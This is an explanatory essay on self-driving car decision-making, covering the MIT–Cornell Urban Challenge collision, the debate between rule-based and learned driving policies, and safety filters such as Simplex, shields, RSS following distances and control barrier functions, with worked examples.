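About four and a half hours into the race, Cornell's Skynet and MIT's Talos collided at low speed. The damage was minor and both cars finished. The two teams pooled their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs what each program was doing.

Skynet's planner had four behaviour states: road, intersection, zone and blockage. The car was turning into a road lined with concrete barriers when its software matched some sensor readings to the wrong object and produced a phantom obstacle. Skynet braked, entered the blockage state and reversed. It tried the turn again, ignoring small obstacles, and again found no path. The software then ignored the lane boundaries as well. It did not allow a second reverse because that could lead to an endless loop, so the car waited where it was.

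Talos came up behind Skynet. A bug had made Talos's lane three metres too wide, so Talos drove round the official car following Skynet when it should have queued. Its software treated anything slower than three metres a second as a fixed object, so Talos planned a path round Skynet that passed close in front, and turned right to line up with its lane. At that moment, a small change in the sensor data gave Skynet a clear path, and it moved off at about 1.5 metres a second. Skynet's behaviour layer ignored Talos because Talos was outside the polygon that represented Skynet's lane. Talos's planner ran out of safe paths about half a second before the impact.

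Fletcher and colleagues list seven contributing factors. They do not assign them to layers, but their description of the software makes this possible:

| Contributing factor | Car | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings matched to the wrong object, creating phantom obstacles | Skynet | Perception |
| Slow-moving objects not tracked as moving | Talos | Perception |
| Lane drawn too wide | Talos | Map that combines perception with driving constraints |
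| Lane drawn too narrow | Skynet | Road model used by the planner |
| No allowance for a stationary car moving off | Talos | Prediction |
| No allowance for a car alongside in the junction | Skynet | Behaviour and motion planning |
| Keeping to the lane took priority over keeping clear of the other car | Talos | Motion planning |

Only one of the seven is even partly in a behaviour layer. Skynet's recovery rules worked as intended, but they acted on false information that the road was blocked. A proof that Skynet reverses only when it classifies its path as blocked would have remained valid throughout.

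Formal checking might still have helped with the car alongside, by requiring that Skynet never move off while it detected another vehicle beside it. But someone would first have had to give the behaviour layer information about vehicles alongside, which its lane polygon left out.

Talos's treatment of slow objects came from an earlier failure. In June 2007, its software still tried to classify objects as vehicles. During a test, it lost track of a car at a junction, recorded it as a new arrival when it detected it again, and went out of turn. The team replaced "vehicle" and "non-vehicle" with "moving" and "static", and set a high speed threshold so that walls and parked cars would not register as moving. This solved the problem at junctions, but it meant that Talos did not predict the motion of a car that was creeping forward. About 90 minutes before it hit Skynet, Talos had also collided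 with a car named Caroline, which it had treated as static too. Urmson and colleagues count only one collision between vehicles in the race, but the MIT and Cornell account includes both.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Boss team relied on testing, and its vehicles drove more than 3,000 kilometres autonomously over 16 months. A playbook listed more than 250 driving events, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction, and described the correct behaviour in each. The team ran plays from the book about once a week, and daily before major events, to check that new code had not broken old behaviour.

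Urmson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal method that could establish the correctness of a vehicle interacting with its surroundings. They thought engineers could prove the correctness of subsystems that do not interact directly with the outside world, such as the planning algorithm. Neither their paper nor the one by Montemerlo and colleagues reports a formal proof of the behaviour layer. Thirteen named states would make a small model for a model checker, although the timers and thresholds that control the transitions would make it larger. Urmson and colleagues expected their method to be insufficient for a commercial vehicle, because developers can easily "teach to the test".

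The race therefore supports the performance claim, within limits. Cars with explicit decision rules drove for hours among other vehicles, at up to about 30 miles an hour. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and officials paused robots to clear traffic jams. Montemerlo and colleagues were unsure whether any of the cars would have acted sensibly in lasting congestion.

The support for the assurance claim is indirect. Two teams could trace a crash step by step through two unrelated programs because the states had names and the cars kept logs. But the assurance claim concerns evidence from before an accident, and a developer could also collect a playbook of test results for a learned policy.

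### What the robotaxis kept and replaced

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and its co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, was a member of the Junior team. Waymo started carrying passengers in Phoenix in 2017. By September 2020, its cars had driven more than 20 million miles in automated mode, 74,000 of them with no human driver.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes how the company evaluates whether its driving software avoids crashes, completes trips and follows driving rules. It lists three methods: hazard analysis, scenario tests and simulated deployments, which include simulating what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. It does not list formal proof. Waymo also had reservations about mathematical models of safe distance, partly because engineers would have to agree on input values for a wide range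 of traffic situations.

The scenario tests resemble the Boss playbook on a larger scale. Because they check what the car does, they work equally well for hand-written rules and a trained network, so a company could replace one with the other and keep its tests.

Engineers have explained more about why companies replaced hand-written parts than about when. One reason concerns how the software describes the scene. According to Understanding AI, programmers of early systems decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Dolgov said nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Waymo's network now learns what to record.

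Boss had already shown that a rule cannot treat two objects differently if the software describes them in the same way. Its software classed an object as a vehicle if it had recently moved and was in a lane or car park, so Boss waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. Learned descriptions can capture such differences, but not as the named facts that a symbolic rule needs.

### From rules to costs

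Some of the decisions in the 2007 cars were already comparisons between numbers. Junior had no "change lane" state. Its planner estimated the cost V(x) of reaching the goal from each place x on the map:

V(x) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + Σ p(y | x, u) V(y) ]

Here u is an action, such as moving to the left lane, c is its cost, mostly in time, and p is the probability that it takes the car to place y. In Junior's planner, the probability of completing a lane change at any given point might be as low as 10%, so waiting until the last moment had a high expected cost. Left turns across traffic carried an extra time penalty. As a result, Junior tended to change lanes early and sometimes took a slight detour to avoid a left turn, though nobody had written a rule for either behaviour.

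Skynet's motion planner adjusted a path to minimise a weighted sum of penalties for sharp curvature, hard acceleration, straying from a target line and passing closer to obstacles than desired, minus a reward for speed. The path also had to stay inside the lane polygon and keep a minimum distance from obstacles, even if breaking these limits would have lowered the sum.

Talos treated one of these limits, its lane boundary, as absolute. When Skynet closed the gap, no path satisfied every limit, and Talos's emergency plan was to brake hard while keeping the steering of the last feasible path, which turned right, towards Skynet. The road was one-way, so Talos could have crossed the left boundary without meeting oncoming traffic. After the collision, Fletcher and colleagues proposed that in an emergency the planner should allow crossing the boundary but penalise it heavily.

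Suppose crossing the boundary costs 50 and a collision costs 10,000. A planner with these costs swerves left, where Talos had no permitted path. The same arithmetic can also lead the car to break a rule it should keep. If waiting costs 1 a second and crossing a stop line on red costs 60, the lowest-cost plan after a little more than a minute may be to go. A developer can raise the 60 or make the stop line an absolute limit again. With costs alone, however, the program has no branch forbidding entry on red that a model checker could follow, and the car's behaviour depends on the total cost for each combination of positions and speeds.

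Someone also has to choose the numbers, such as how many seconds of waiting are worth one crossed line. Tesla used to prefer explicit software because it was "so much easier to debug", Ashok Elluswamy said in a talk reported by Understanding AI, but he found value judgements of this kind hard to put into code.

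## The case for letting a learned policy decide

Ashok Elluswamy found some value judgements hard to put into code. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) showed a video of one such case, in which a Tesla on a two-way road steers round a large puddle through the oncoming lane. A programmer might start with a rule against entering the oncoming lane and a rule for avoiding puddles, but here the two conflict. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and on how much of the road the cameras can see, because an oncoming car may be out of view. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) calls such a choice a "tiny trolley problem", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between two harms.

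Elluswamy and Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, argue that a trained network handles these choices better than rules do. They say that human preferences are hard to write in code, that the interface between perception and planning loses information, that developers can improve one network as a whole, and that adding data scales better than adding engineers. Both work for companies that sell driving software, and most of their figures come from those companies.

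### Preferences that are hard to write down

Elluswamy's simplest example is braking for an obstacle. A car travelling at 15 metres a second needs about 56 metres to stop if it slows by 2 metres a second every second, and about 28 metres if it brakes twice as hard. Either way it can stop in time, but passengers dislike braking too late, and braking too early makes the trip slower. The preferred balance changes with speed and situation, so Elluswamy says programmers can't write it in code, "at least not very well". A network can learn it from recordings of people driving.

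This example is mostly about comfort. Both stops would satisfy any sensible safety rule, so a symbolic decision layer could leave the choice between them to a trained controller. The puddle is a harder case for the symbolic side because one option risks a head-on collision.

Human drivers are also an imperfect source of values. In August 2023, Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on public roads. InsideEVs reported that the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy, citing Tesla's data, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. A programmer can write a rule to stop at the line, but a network that imitates drivers will learn to roll past it unless its developers correct for this, for instance by selecting the rare recordings in which someone stopped.

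Mobileye, a company that develops competing driving systems, objects to leaving such trade-offs inside a network. Its example is a car's speed on a residential road lined with parked vehicles, where driving slowly is safer if a child runs out but driving very slowly impedes everybody else. Mobileye wants the balance to be transparent so that society can have a say in it through regulation. A network that learned its speed from drivers also balances the two, but nobody chose that balance or can look it up. The difficulty of writing down a trade-off is a good reason for engineers to prefer learning it, but a weaker reason for a regulator to accept the result.

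### What the interface loses

Two other videos show a Tesla waiting while some chickens cross the road, including one that lags behind, and reversing to go round geese that are standing still. Elluswamy says the car has to notice how the birds' legs are moving to tell the two cases apart. In a modular stack, perception would have to pass this information to the planner, and he asks whether the developers should add "a chicken leg detector". If the interface carries only positions and velocities, the planner cannot distinguish a paused chicken from a resting goose.

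An interface between perception and planning can lose information but cannot add any. A planner with the camera images can compute the summary that perception would have produced from them, so the best possible planner with the images is at least as good as the best possible planner with the summary. Elluswamy's June 2026 talk, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, makes the corresponding claim that modular systems have a low "ceiling".

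The ceiling does not determine how well a trained network will drive. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces a post in which Elluswamy estimates the size of the task. Seven cameras record 36 frames a second at 5 million pixels each, and the network needs perhaps 30 seconds of history. In patches of 5 by 5 pixels, that is about 1.5 billion patches, which he rounds up to 2 billion pieces of input after adding maps, speed and sound. The network must reduce them to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so much input, it can find false patterns, and Elluswamy gives the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. An interface that leaves out the branches also prevents this mistake.

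Elluswamy's argument for improving the network as a whole concerns training. When a planned path is wrong, the training program calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights would reduce the error. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as saying that these corrections flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". If developers instead train the perception module alone to draw boxes round vehicles, an error of 30 centimetres counts equally whether the vehicle is across the street or about to scrape the car's mirror. Joint training gives more weight to the second error because it affects the path. But developers can also jointly train a system with named intermediate outputs, as UniAD's did, so this argument supports joint training but not removing the interface.

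Elluswamy also says that a large network trained on all the difficult cases at once avoids the "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one fault causes another. Retraining to fix a fault can still cause new ones, because it changes weights that the network uses in many situations. He acknowledges that developers need good tests to catch this. Tesla therefore recreates old failures in a simulator that generates video and checks what the new version does. In one of these failures, the car passed too close to a person walking a dog at night.

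### Data and engineers

Rule-based systems need "an army of engineers to hand-code", Kendall says in Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*. Tesla and Wayve hope to replace much of this labour with recorded driving. Elluswamy says that Tesla's fleet can generate 500 years of driving a day. Most of it is routine, so software in the cars picks out unusual events, such as a fire engine crossing, for Tesla to collect. He describes this as on the right side of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's term for the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake hand-built knowledge.

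Kendall's evidence is the speed at which Wayve's software adapts to new places. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, he says Wayve first drove in Tokyo four months before it gave journalists rides there in a Nissan. He also says that when Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, the system needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of its best performance, and that each later market has needed less. Elluswamy claims that Tesla released its software in China without training it on any data from China. Neither company has published these results in a form that outsiders could check.

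According to Kendall, Wayve's measures of safety and comfort hardly change from one country to another, but road signs, navigation and local driving customs have been more difficult. The software learned to turn right at red lights in the United States and had to learn not to in Germany. A programmer could handle this with one setting for each country. Learning from data seems efficient for behavior such as how people edge past each other in a narrow street, but inefficient for written laws.

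Learning also leaves plenty of work for engineers, who decide which events the cars should look for, assemble the tests and design the rewards. Elluswamy calls the preparation of test sets "very tedious work". In reply to an audience question after his February 2026 talk, he said that Tesla penalises collisions when its network trains in simulation, and that it can use "explicit collision checks" to do so. Tesla's developers can therefore write down at least one forbidden outcome, even if the car doesn't consult it while driving.

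### Twenty conditions and a double-parked van

The most general argument for learning is that there are too many situations for anyone to write rules about. Suppose a programmer describes a street with twenty yes/no conditions, such as whether the light is red, whether a pedestrian is ahead and whether the road is wet. As with the junction agent's beliefs, each condition doubles the number of combinations, giving 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost nine years of eight-hour days, at 250 working days a year.

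The programmer could instead write one rule for each condition. Twenty rules form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and the rules in any pair may conflict when both conditions hold. There are also 1,140 groups of three. Kendall similarly describes a corner case as several edge cases that occur together.

A van double-parked beside a solid line shows how exceptions to driving rules multiply. Each rule in the table handles the failure in the row above it.

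| | Rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never cross a solid line. | The van blocks the lane, and the car waits behind it for an hour. |
| 2 | Cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle. | The van is queueing at a red light. |
| 3 | Do not pass a vehicle that is queueing. | The van is parked, and a car is coming the other way. |
| 4 | Do not pass while a car is coming. | A car is coming but is still hidden by a bend. |
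| 5 | Do not pass without a clear view of the road. | The van itself blocks the view, so the car never moves. |
| 6 | Edge out until the view is clear. | The van's driver is stepping down into the road. |
| 7 | If someone may be beside the van, leave an extra metre. | The car now stands further into the oncoming lane while it waits for a view. |

Rule 7 increases the danger that rule 4 was meant to prevent. The programmer has used six conditions so far, which give 64 combinations, and still needs more. For example, rule 2 would send the car past a school bus letting children out, because the bus is also a stationary vehicle.

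A learned policy has no such list. Its developers train the network to imitate recordings of people passing parked vans. Kendall cites smooth driving around double-parked vehicles as something Wayve's system has learned. He also describes the car edging forward at a turn with a blocked view, which is the behaviour rule 6 is meant to prescribe.

### How far the argument reaches

The million combinations do not require a million rules. Rules 4 and 5 both exist to make sure that the car can get back into its lane before it meets anyone. If the car has to travel a distance L in the oncoming lane, one inequality covers both:

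clear distance ≥ L × (1 + v_oncoming / v_car)

Suppose L is 30 metres, the car moves at 5 metres a second and oncoming traffic travels at up to 15. The manoeuvre takes six seconds, during which an oncoming car covers up to 90 metres, so the car needs 120 metres of clear road. The programmer never has to mention bends, hills, fog or parked lorries, because each shortens the clear distance. The same inequality works for the puddle and, like Boss's test for gaps in traffic, applies to any speed and distance.

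Formulas have weaknesses too. Someone has to choose the assumed approach speed of 15 metres a second, and a driver approaching at 25 would require 180 metres. The perception system also has to output how much of the road it has observed to be clear. But the formula generalises to cases that nobody listed, and anyone can see how by reading it.

The figure of 190 possible conflicts is also too high for some decisions. At a junction where the car can only enter or wait, two rules conflict only if one requires entering and the other forbids it. The most possible is 100 conflicting pairs, with ten rules of each sort. With three rules that require entering and 17 that forbid it, there are 51. If all twenty forbid entering, there are none, because a car that waits obeys them all.

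Combinations are therefore much less of a problem for rules that forbid actions than for rules that choose them. "Do not enter on red" covers 524,288 of the 1,048,576 combinations, whatever the other 19 conditions are. Adding prohibitions for a pedestrian ahead and for the lack of a safe gap brings the total to 917,504, or seven-eighths of the combinations. In the remaining eighth, the car still needs to decide how fast to go, how close to pass and whether to edge forward, and rules for those choices would need more and more exceptions, as the van did.

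Some prohibitions are less robust. "Never cross a solid line" was the first rule to fail in the table, and Elluswamy's puddle example is an exception to a prohibition on entering the oncoming lane. The prohibitions that hold up best concern outcomes that almost nothing justifies, such as hitting a person. Even these are not enough to drive with, because a car could obey them all by staying parked.

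In the Sequoia Capital interview, Kendall says that combining a rule-based stack with a learned one can produce the "worst of both worlds", or just add cost and complexity. This worry is reasonable when both systems choose the car's behaviour. It applies less clearly to a learned policy constrained by a handful of prohibitions, and he agrees in the same interview that Wayve cannot simply add data and hope that the network's errors go away.

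Rare combinations of conditions are a problem for learned policies as well, because they leave gaps in the training data. Suppose several unusual conditions are each present for 1% of driving time, independently of one another. Tesla's fleet drives about 500 years, or 4.4 million hours, every day. It would encounter a given combination of three conditions for more than four hours a day, a combination of five for about a second and a half a day, and a combination of six for about one second every two months. Real conditions are not independent, since rain and poor visibility go together, so some combinations will be more common than this and others rarer.

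A network doesn't need an example of every combination, just as a rule doesn't have to list them all. But nobody can tell from a network's weights how it will generalise, so its developers have to find out by testing. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour end-to-end learning, write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that a network trained to imitate people can struggle in rare cases because examples are sparse or absent, and because people themselves react inconsistently to unusual events. Developers therefore continue training in simulation, where they can create rare events and reward safe responses. How well this works depends on the rewards and on how realistic the simulator is.

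Vijay Badrinarayanan, a vice president at Wayve, says that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in unpredictable situations, while human drivers stay safe by acting conservatively when they don't know what will happen next (*Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026). Rules can express that policy too, as Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues showed with their principle for low confidence in perception. Both approaches depend on detecting the uncertainty.

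Elluswamy and Kendall's argument is strongest for situations that no list of conditions describes. Kendall mentions a worker at a pedestrian crossing who was unrolling something like a carpet but did not intend to step out. A list of twenty conditions, or even two hundred, would probably omit this case. A symbolic layer would have to treat the worker as a pedestrian who is about to cross or as one who is not. A trained network can at least respond to details that nobody named, although a good response to this worker is not evidence that it will respond well to another unforeseen situation.

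### The industry's move to learned driving

Engineers experimented with learned driving long before companies depended on it. A steering network called DAVE in 2004 and NVIDIA's successor to it in 2016 could follow a road from camera images, but only in fairly simple highway conditions. In 2018, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo published *ChauffeurNet*, a learned planner that used a simplified top-down picture of the road instead of camera images. They found that imitating good drivers was not enough, so they added examples in which the car had drifted off course or was about to crash. These systems are too old to show much about what a current one can do.

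Tesla switched to a learned policy in stages. Musk demonstrated version 12 of FSD in August 2023, and Tesla released it in 2024. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, one network trained on millions of video clips replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for city streets. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla kept its hand-written commands on highways until the end of September 2024.

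Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car. @IT (2026), a Japanese trade publication, reports that a very small number ran without an employee from January 2026. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved the version for private cars, which a driver must supervise. Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla had shipped the supervised version to 1.3 million vehicles and was running robotaxis without a driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

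Wayve sells its system to car manufacturers, and signed production agreements with Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz within nine months. Musa (2026) reports in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* that the Mercedes agreement, dated 22 September 2026, will put the software into Mercedes models within two years. Nissan plans to use it in a van in Japan by March 2028. Wayve also began carrying Uber passengers in London on 3 September, with a supervising driver on board, according to ClubAlfa's *Wayve conquista Mercedes*. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, said in a November announcement that it would train Wayve's networks and that Wayve's data comes from more than 70 countries.

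Waymo has moved in the same direction, but not as far. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (26 August 2026), it says that it has replaced "modular spaghetti", in which each narrow task has its own model, with fewer and larger models. It rejects a single network from pixels to steering and keeps a separate component that checks proposed paths. This is why Reuters could report in July that Waymo uses end-to-end AI after @IT had written in June that it does not; the two used the term differently.

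The evidence on Chinese manufacturers is thinner. Denar.mk's *„Mercedes-Benz“ се потпира на „Wayve“ за да ги стигне кинеските конкуренти*, which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that Xpeng, like Tesla, invests in its own driving software. The Chinese supplier Momenta has provided Mercedes with software for its cars in China since the end of 2025. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced that BYD and Geely had become partners in Alpamayo, its end-to-end driving model. None of this shows how much hand-written code remains in the cars.

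Most cars sold with these systems still require a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Manufacturers' decisions to use the systems are good evidence that they expect learned driving to sell and improve. They are weaker evidence that anyone is ready to let a network decide alone, because the driver remains responsible for catching its mistakes.

Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Wayve's customer Nissan, told Reuters that Wayve's system was the "most advanced" but that it was difficult to see how it makes decisions. The Financial Times reported that Nissan's engineers were divided, with some worried that they would not be able to establish the cause of an accident or who was responsible. Kendall replied that Wayve has tools to measure its system's results and check its abilities. He had earlier called it naive to expect engineers to trace the behaviour of a complex intelligent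 machine to a single line of code. Engineers can do this with the Rule 170 agent, but that program is very small.

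## Rule-based checks around a learned policy: how shields and safety filters work

Nissan's difficulty in seeing how Wayve's network makes decisions would matter less if a small, readable program tested each decision before the car carried it out. In such designs, the learned policy still drives, but a simpler fallback behaviour, such as braking, takes over when a proposed action fails the test. The safety proofs cover only the test and the fallback, so they hold for any network, including a retrained one.

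### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this pattern in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), Sha's doctoral student, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting method is correct but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast method inside a verified wrapper, which lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then tests whether the output is in order. If the fast method takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow method sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast method does, and would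 be even if a person replaced it.

Driving commands are harder to check because nobody can say whether pressing the accelerator slightly harder was correct. Sha proposes testing where a command would lead. A simple, well-understood controller can recover the machine from only some states. The system rejects any command from the complex controller that might take the machine outside those states, and accepts the rest without proof that they are correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight-control software and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable while the normal one is flying it.

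The system has to switch to the simple controller early enough to prevent an accident. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides about Sha's 2001 article, points out that braking just before a car hits a wall won't prevent the collision. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region inside the permitted states, from which the simple controller can always recover the machine. Foo already gives neural networks as an example of the hard-to-verify technology that belongs on the complex side.

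Sha's guarantee holds only if faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one runs in time, and it works despite every fault the engineers have assumed could happen.

### Working out a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how a computer can construct the test automatically. Engineers supply a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. The computer treats the task as a game in which the environment and the system take turns, with the environment moving first. The system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in that region.

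In a small example that can be solved by hand, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The gap g is a whole number of car lengths, and the closing speed c is 0, 1 or 2 lengths per step. At each step the policy can change c by at most 1, and then g falls by the new c. The car crashes if g falls below 0.

To find the winning region, start with every state where g is at least 0 and remove those from which every action leads out of the set:

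- At c = 0 the car can stay where it is, so every gap is safe.
- At c = 1 it can brake to 0 without using any of the gap, so again every gap is safe.
- At c = 2 it can only brake to 1, which uses one length, so it needs a gap of at least 1.

This removes one state, g = 0 with c = 2. Repeating the step removes no others, so the calculation is finished. The table shows what the shield allows in each state.

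| Gap | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hold | Brake | Crash unavoidable |
| 1 | Hold, accelerate | Brake, hold | Brake |
| 2 | Hold, accelerate | Brake, hold | Brake |
| 3 or more | Hold, accelerate | Brake, hold, accelerate | Brake, hold |

At g = 2 and c = 1, holding speed leads to g = 1 and c = 1, which is in the winning region, so the shield allows it. Accelerating leads to g = 0 and c = 2. The car has not crashed yet, but it will at the next step whatever it does, so the shield blocks accelerating. A test that looked only one step ahead would have allowed the car to accelerate.

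Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model allows could then force a violation. Their example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Combining the rule with the model gives a game of 602 states. The shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add as much as six litres.

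Engineers can put a shield before or after the learner. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner checks the action it chose and replaces that action with a safe one if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a network that was trained without a shield.

The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose the road may be slippery, so that a braking action sometimes leaves c unchanged. If this can happen once during an approach, the car needs a gap of at least 1 at c = 1 and at least 3 at c = 2. If it can happen at every step, only the states with c = 0 are safe, so the shield never lets the car move towards the obstacle, which makes the car useless. If the model instead assumes that braking always works, the proof does not apply on a slippery road.

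Alshiekh and colleagues' construction also counts the game as won if the environment does something the model rules out, and the shield allows every action from then on. This is logically reasonable, since the proof doesn't cover such an environment, but a car would need to respond more cautiously when it detects that its model is wrong.

### The RSS following distance

A table of states works for a few gaps and speeds, but a real car's speed and distance vary continuously. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) instead used a set of formulas they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

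They were looking for an alternative to evidence from miles driven. To show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, its developers would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. They also thought it impossible to guarantee that a car is never in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes one. It formalises five common-sense rules:

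1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Do not insist on having priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without creating a different one.

The formula for the rule about hitting someone from behind is based on the worst case. The car in front, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, b_front. The car behind, travelling at v_r, accelerates at a rate a during its response time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least b_rear.

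- During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
- While braking, it travels a further (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_rear.
- The front car travels v_f² / 2b_front before it stops.

The rear car must have room for its own stopping distance, minus the distance that the front car covers:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_rear − v_f² / 2b_front

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

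Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_rear is 4 and b_front is 8. The rear car travels 10 + 0.25 metres before it brakes and 441 / 8 = 55.1 metres while braking. The front car travels 400 / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 40.4 metres. Other assumptions about braking give very different answers:

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
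|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 22.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 27.0 |
| 6 | Stops instantly | 47.0 |

If engineers assume that their car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it will follow at 22 metres. If the road is wet and the car can manage only 4, it will hit the stationary car in front at about 12 metres a second, even though it obeyed the formula throughout. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that "the inductive proof breaks" if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and that traffic no longer flows normally if engineers assume it can stop instantly. They want regulators to set the values. Waymo's reservation about such models in 2020 was also that it is difficult to agree on the inputs.

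When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS allows the car to accelerate by no more than a during the response time. After that, the car must brake by at least b_rear until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold and no car drives backwards.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) fits the Simplex pattern closely. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the automated driving system is the complex controller and the braking that RSS prescribes is the simple one. A decision module switches to braking when the RSS condition fails, and back when the condition holds with some margin. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to show that cars following RSS do not collide in the direction of travel, and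 converts the verified model into Python code that keeps the proven properties.

A proved formula can still miss cases. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found one in which the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, and the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car stops in a shorter distance. But the rear car speeds up during the response time while the front car slows down, and it gains 1.9 metres before its better brakes begin to reopen the gap. If it started less than 1.9 metres behind, it would hit the front car before stopping. The original proof was valid but did not cover this case, because it assumed that the rear car brakes less hard.

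Koopman and colleagues also list many reasons the braking values vary, including hills, bends, worn tyres, overheated brakes and the strength of the other driver's leg. A distance that is safe on an icy hill would be far too long on a dry, flat road. They propose dividing driving conditions into small categories, each with strict limits on the values, so that the proof holds within each category. The uncertainty is then whether the car has identified the right category.

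### Correcting a command

Simplex replaces the complex controller altogether when a test fails. Many newer filters make a smaller change and choose the permitted command that is closest to the one the policy proposed. Mathematicians call this projection. If x₀ is the proposed command and C is the set of permitted commands, the filter solves:

x* = the x in C that minimises ½‖x − x₀‖²

Suppose the command consists of two numbers, one for throttle and brake on a scale from 1 (full throttle) to −1 (full brake), and one for steering on a similar scale. The policy proposes 0.6 and 0.1, and a rule requires the first number to be at most −0.3. The closest permitted command is −0.3 and 0.1, so the car brakes but keeps the policy's steering.

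Control barrier functions are a common way to define the permitted set when the state is continuous. Engineers define a quantity h that measures the remaining safety margin and must never fall below zero. They then limit how fast it may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so h can approach zero but never become negative.

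For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d, an obvious choice is h = d − v²/2b, the distance that would remain after braking to a stop at rate b. The limit then becomes a cap on the car's acceleration:

acceleration ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table gives the cap for a car travelling at 15 metres a second, with b = 6 and α = 0.5.

| Distance (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
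|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41.25 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 31.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 21.25 | −1.75 |
| 30 | 11.25 | −3.75 |
| 18.75 | 0 | −6 |

If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter allows it at 60 metres, reduces it to 0.25 m/s² at 50 metres, and makes the car brake gently at 40 metres. A switch that acted only at the last safe moment would do nothing until 18.75 metres and then brake as hard as possible. A larger α makes the filter behave more like this switch.

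When the margin reaches zero, the cap is −6, the braking that the engineers assumed, so the car always has a permitted command. This is no longer true on a road where the car can brake at no more than 4. Finding an h for which a permitted command always exists is also much harder when other vehicles are moving around the car.

### Five rules around a trained network

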